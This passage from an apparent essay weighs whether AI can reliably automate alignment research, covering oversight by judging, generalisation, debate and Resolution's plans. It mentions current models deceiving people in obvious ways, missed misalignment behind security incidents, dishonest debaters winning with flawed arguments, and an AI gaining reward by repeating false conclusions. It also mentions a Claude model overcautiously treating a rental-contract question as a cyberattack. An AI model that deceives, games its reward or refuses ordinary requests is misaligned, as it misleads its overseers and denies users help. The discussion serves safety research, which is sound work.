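Leike acknowledges exceptions. Buyers of food supplements can't tell what is in a pill without a laboratory, and many pills on the market don't contain what the label claims. He also leaves open how much easier judging is when people can't try something out. If a program might be dangerous to run, finding a hidden flaw by reading the code could be harder than rewriting the program from scratch. An untested method for aligning superintelligence resembles such a program. Leike's principle probably holds for most alignment research, but it is least reliable where Bowkis and colleagues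 see the greatest danger.

His best reply is that human researchers have the same problem. If nobody could recognise a good solution to alignment, a person who found one couldn't convince anyone else to use it. Bowkis and colleagues would largely agree, since they expect undetected errors in human research too. Keeping AI out of alignment research therefore wouldn't make safety assessments reliable, though it might leave fewer errors of the kinds people miss.

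In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) is more optimistic overall than he was in 2022, but he concedes that his team at Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. He thinks automated alignment research may not have to wait for these tasks to be solved. Researchers can already score progress in several areas, for example by using AI to audit models. Where AI has poor judgement about which ideas are worth trying, it could try many of them, filter the results and repeat the most interesting experiments. People could also keep making the hardest judgements, which take up only a small part of a researcher's time, so automating everything else would still speed up the work enormously.

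Repeating an experiment can show whether the first result was luck, but not whether the experiment measures the right thing. If an honesty test actually measures how polite a model is, a thousand repeats will give the same misleading answer. The scores could also measure the wrong thing. Leike called automated auditing the best measure of alignment available, though a very imperfect one, and Anthropic's audits missed the misalignment behind its security incidents later that year. The other part of his plan, in which people make the hard judgements, is safer. But if AI does the rest of the work ten times as fast, people will have ten times as many results to judge.

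### Starting with research that people can check

Carlsmith hopes that automating checkable research first will help people judge the rest. He distinguishes three kinds of research: work that aims to raise a number, such as a benchmark score; normal science, in which researchers test hypotheses or check mathematics; and conceptual research, in which they mostly have to think. People have a good record of judging normal science, but a much worse one in philosophy and in predicting the distant future. A lot of alignment research is normal science, so AI has plenty to start with.

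AI agents could help find better ways of judging the conceptual part of alignment research by running thousands of experiments in which the researchers know the right answer but the person judging the AI's work does not. The researchers would give different judges different kinds of help and see which kind led them to the truth most often. Bowkis and colleagues suggest similar experiments that give non-experts tasks only an expert can judge, so that the non-experts stand in for people supervising an AI that knows more than they do. Bowkis and colleagues would also test agents on research problems that people solved too recently for the solutions to appear in the agents' training data.

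These experiments can use weak models in harmless settings, so researchers can make mistakes and keep trying. This is the strongest part of Carlsmith's case, because it shows that the decision to use a powerful AI has to be right the first time, but not all the research before it does. If the experiments produced better ways of judging research, the people making that decision would be less likely to get it wrong.

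Somebody would still have to decide whether methods that worked on weak models would work on a much stronger one, and experiments on weak models cannot settle that. Bowkis and colleagues note that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models write down what they intend to do or deceive people in obvious ways. A method that catches such a model might miss one that does neither. Carlsmith's order would leave less to judge at the end, but whoever made that judgement still could not check the answer.

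Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that other research has the same difficulty. If nobody can judge an AI's work on making AI more capable, that work will slow down too, and companies will have a commercial reason to find a solution. But he cautions that mistakes in other fields may do less damage, and that the solution could arrive after AI has become dangerous.

### Training on easier tasks

If human approval is a poor guide on a hard task, developers could instead train an AI on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over, which researchers call generalisation. Suppose developers want an AI to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, but they can't reliably tell a good design from a bad one. They could train the AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and check its predictions by running the tests. An AI that got very good at this might have learned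 enough about what makes models honest to design better experiments.

The AI might instead have learned only how models behave in those tests. If the tests don't measure honesty well, practice at predicting their results will not help much. The developers also can't check whether the skill has carried over, because that would require judging the designs, which they already couldn't do.

Dario Amodei and others hope that training on a growing range of checkable tasks will eventually produce good judgement in general. AI models already write well, although nobody has an exact test for good writing. Bowkis and colleagues don't find this example reassuring, because people can tell good writing from bad fairly reliably, so developers can train models on their opinions. The models' success at writing may therefore be weak evidence that they will do well on tasks where people's opinions are unreliable.

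Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's three co-authors, has distrusted generalisation for years. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he recalled arguing about it with Amodei in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as it became more capable. Irving expected something to change once AI passed human level, because all the training data would come from below that level.

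Irving gave an example from Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind built in about 2022. The researchers trained it to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, and it did so fairly well. When they then trained it to write poetry, it would readily write horribly racist poems. Today's much more capable models would probably not make that mistake, which supports Amodei's side. But Irving told 80,000 Hours that a recent Claude model had treated a question about his rental contract as a possible cyberattack. He accepts that better models may generalise better, but he objects to companies relying on generalisation as heavily as they now do.

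Leike is also wary of relying on generalisation alone. In 2022, he compared it to "flying blind", because developers who stop checking an AI's work may not discover until far too late that its good behaviour has stopped generalising. He would use generalisation to reduce the work of checking, but have people keep checking a random sample of every kind of task.

Researchers could make this remedy safer in two ways. They could develop a theory that predicts when a skill will carry over, but no such theory is good enough yet. Or they could get better at judging the hard task, at least often enough to see whether training on the easy one has worked. That would require scalable oversight.

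### Breaking a judgement into pieces

Many methods of scalable oversight split a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. If one claims that a long proof is correct, the other points to the step it thinks is wrong, and the judge only has to check that step. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help a person judge an answer, and other assistants help people judge the first assistants' work.

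When a safety assessment is split into smaller questions, some of them are still fuzzy. One might be how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model reveals about the next large one. Experts could disagree about the answer, and a mistake could undermine every conclusion that depends on it. Splitting the assessment still helps if each question is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. Carlsmith doubts that people picked from an online job site could judge new work in string theory, even with AI help, and people might be in much the same position with a superintelligence.

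Combining the judgments on separate pieces is also hard. A proof fails if one step fails, so the judge in a debate can concentrate on a single step. The ten papers on the new model aren't linked like the steps of a proof. Even if a judge correctly found that each paper, taken alone, doubles the odds of safety, simply combining those verdicts could underestimate the risk by a factor of 50. Bowkis and colleagues know of no method that handles this properly.

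Researchers found another weakness in debate by testing it on people. While Irving was at OpenAI, he hired Beth Barnes to run experiments in which people debated the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to prevent them, but one trick still worked. The dishonest debater gave a long, complicated argument that contained a mistake, and neither debater knew where it was. The honest debater could say only that something seemed wrong, and the dishonest one could reply that anyone who really knew of a mistake would point it out. Irving told 80,000 Hours that there is still no good solution.

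In such cases, Leike would discard any work that an AI cannot support with evidence people can check. This would lose some good ideas, and people might have to do some tasks themselves, but he thinks alignment research could tolerate these drawbacks. The rule is sensible when reviewers can see that evidence is missing, but it helps less with a long argument that appears to contain all the evidence it needs.

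To deal with the volume of research, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI condense a large body of work into a few new studies. A second AI would read only these and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and the developers would reward the first AI when the predictions were right. People could then check a few studies instead of thousands. But if the original papers shared a false assumption, the first AI would earn the most reward by reproducing their false conclusions. The mistake would be easier for a person to find, but it would be just as convincing.

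### The critics' own attempt

Irving and Jacob Pfau, two of the four critics who argued that automated alignment research is harder than people think, have now set out to do it. In June 2026, they helped found a nonprofit research organisation with colleagues from the Institute and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported its launch under the name Sequent, but it is now called Resolution. The founders plan to use AI heavily, but to check ideas against both experiments and mathematical theory.

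Suppose a wrong idea has a one-in-five chance of passing the experiments and the same chance of passing the theoretical check. If the two checks fail independently, only one wrong idea in 25 passes both. If they rely on the same mistaken assumption, as many as one in five could still get through. Theory and experiments are different enough that they will probably share fewer assumptions than ten experiments would. But Resolution's proofs will describe simplified versions of AI training, and somebody will have to judge whether a real system is similar enough for the proofs to apply.

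The founders say they are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are not scheming. Resolution later announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, $52 million of which depends on hiring and computing needs. In the announcement, it said it aimed either to make alignment more certain or to find evidence of why it is hard. An error in the second kind of result would be less dangerous. If AI agents wrongly concluded that a method of alignment would fail, a company might lose a few months by dropping it, but it might be unable to make up the lost time if they wrongly concluded that the method would work.

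Irving thinks the AI companies' current mix of methods could succeed, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. When 80,000 Hours asked him for the right time to slow down, he said now, and added that a careful analysis would probably show the right time had already passed. He thought it would be hard for one company to slow down alone, but that an agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough.
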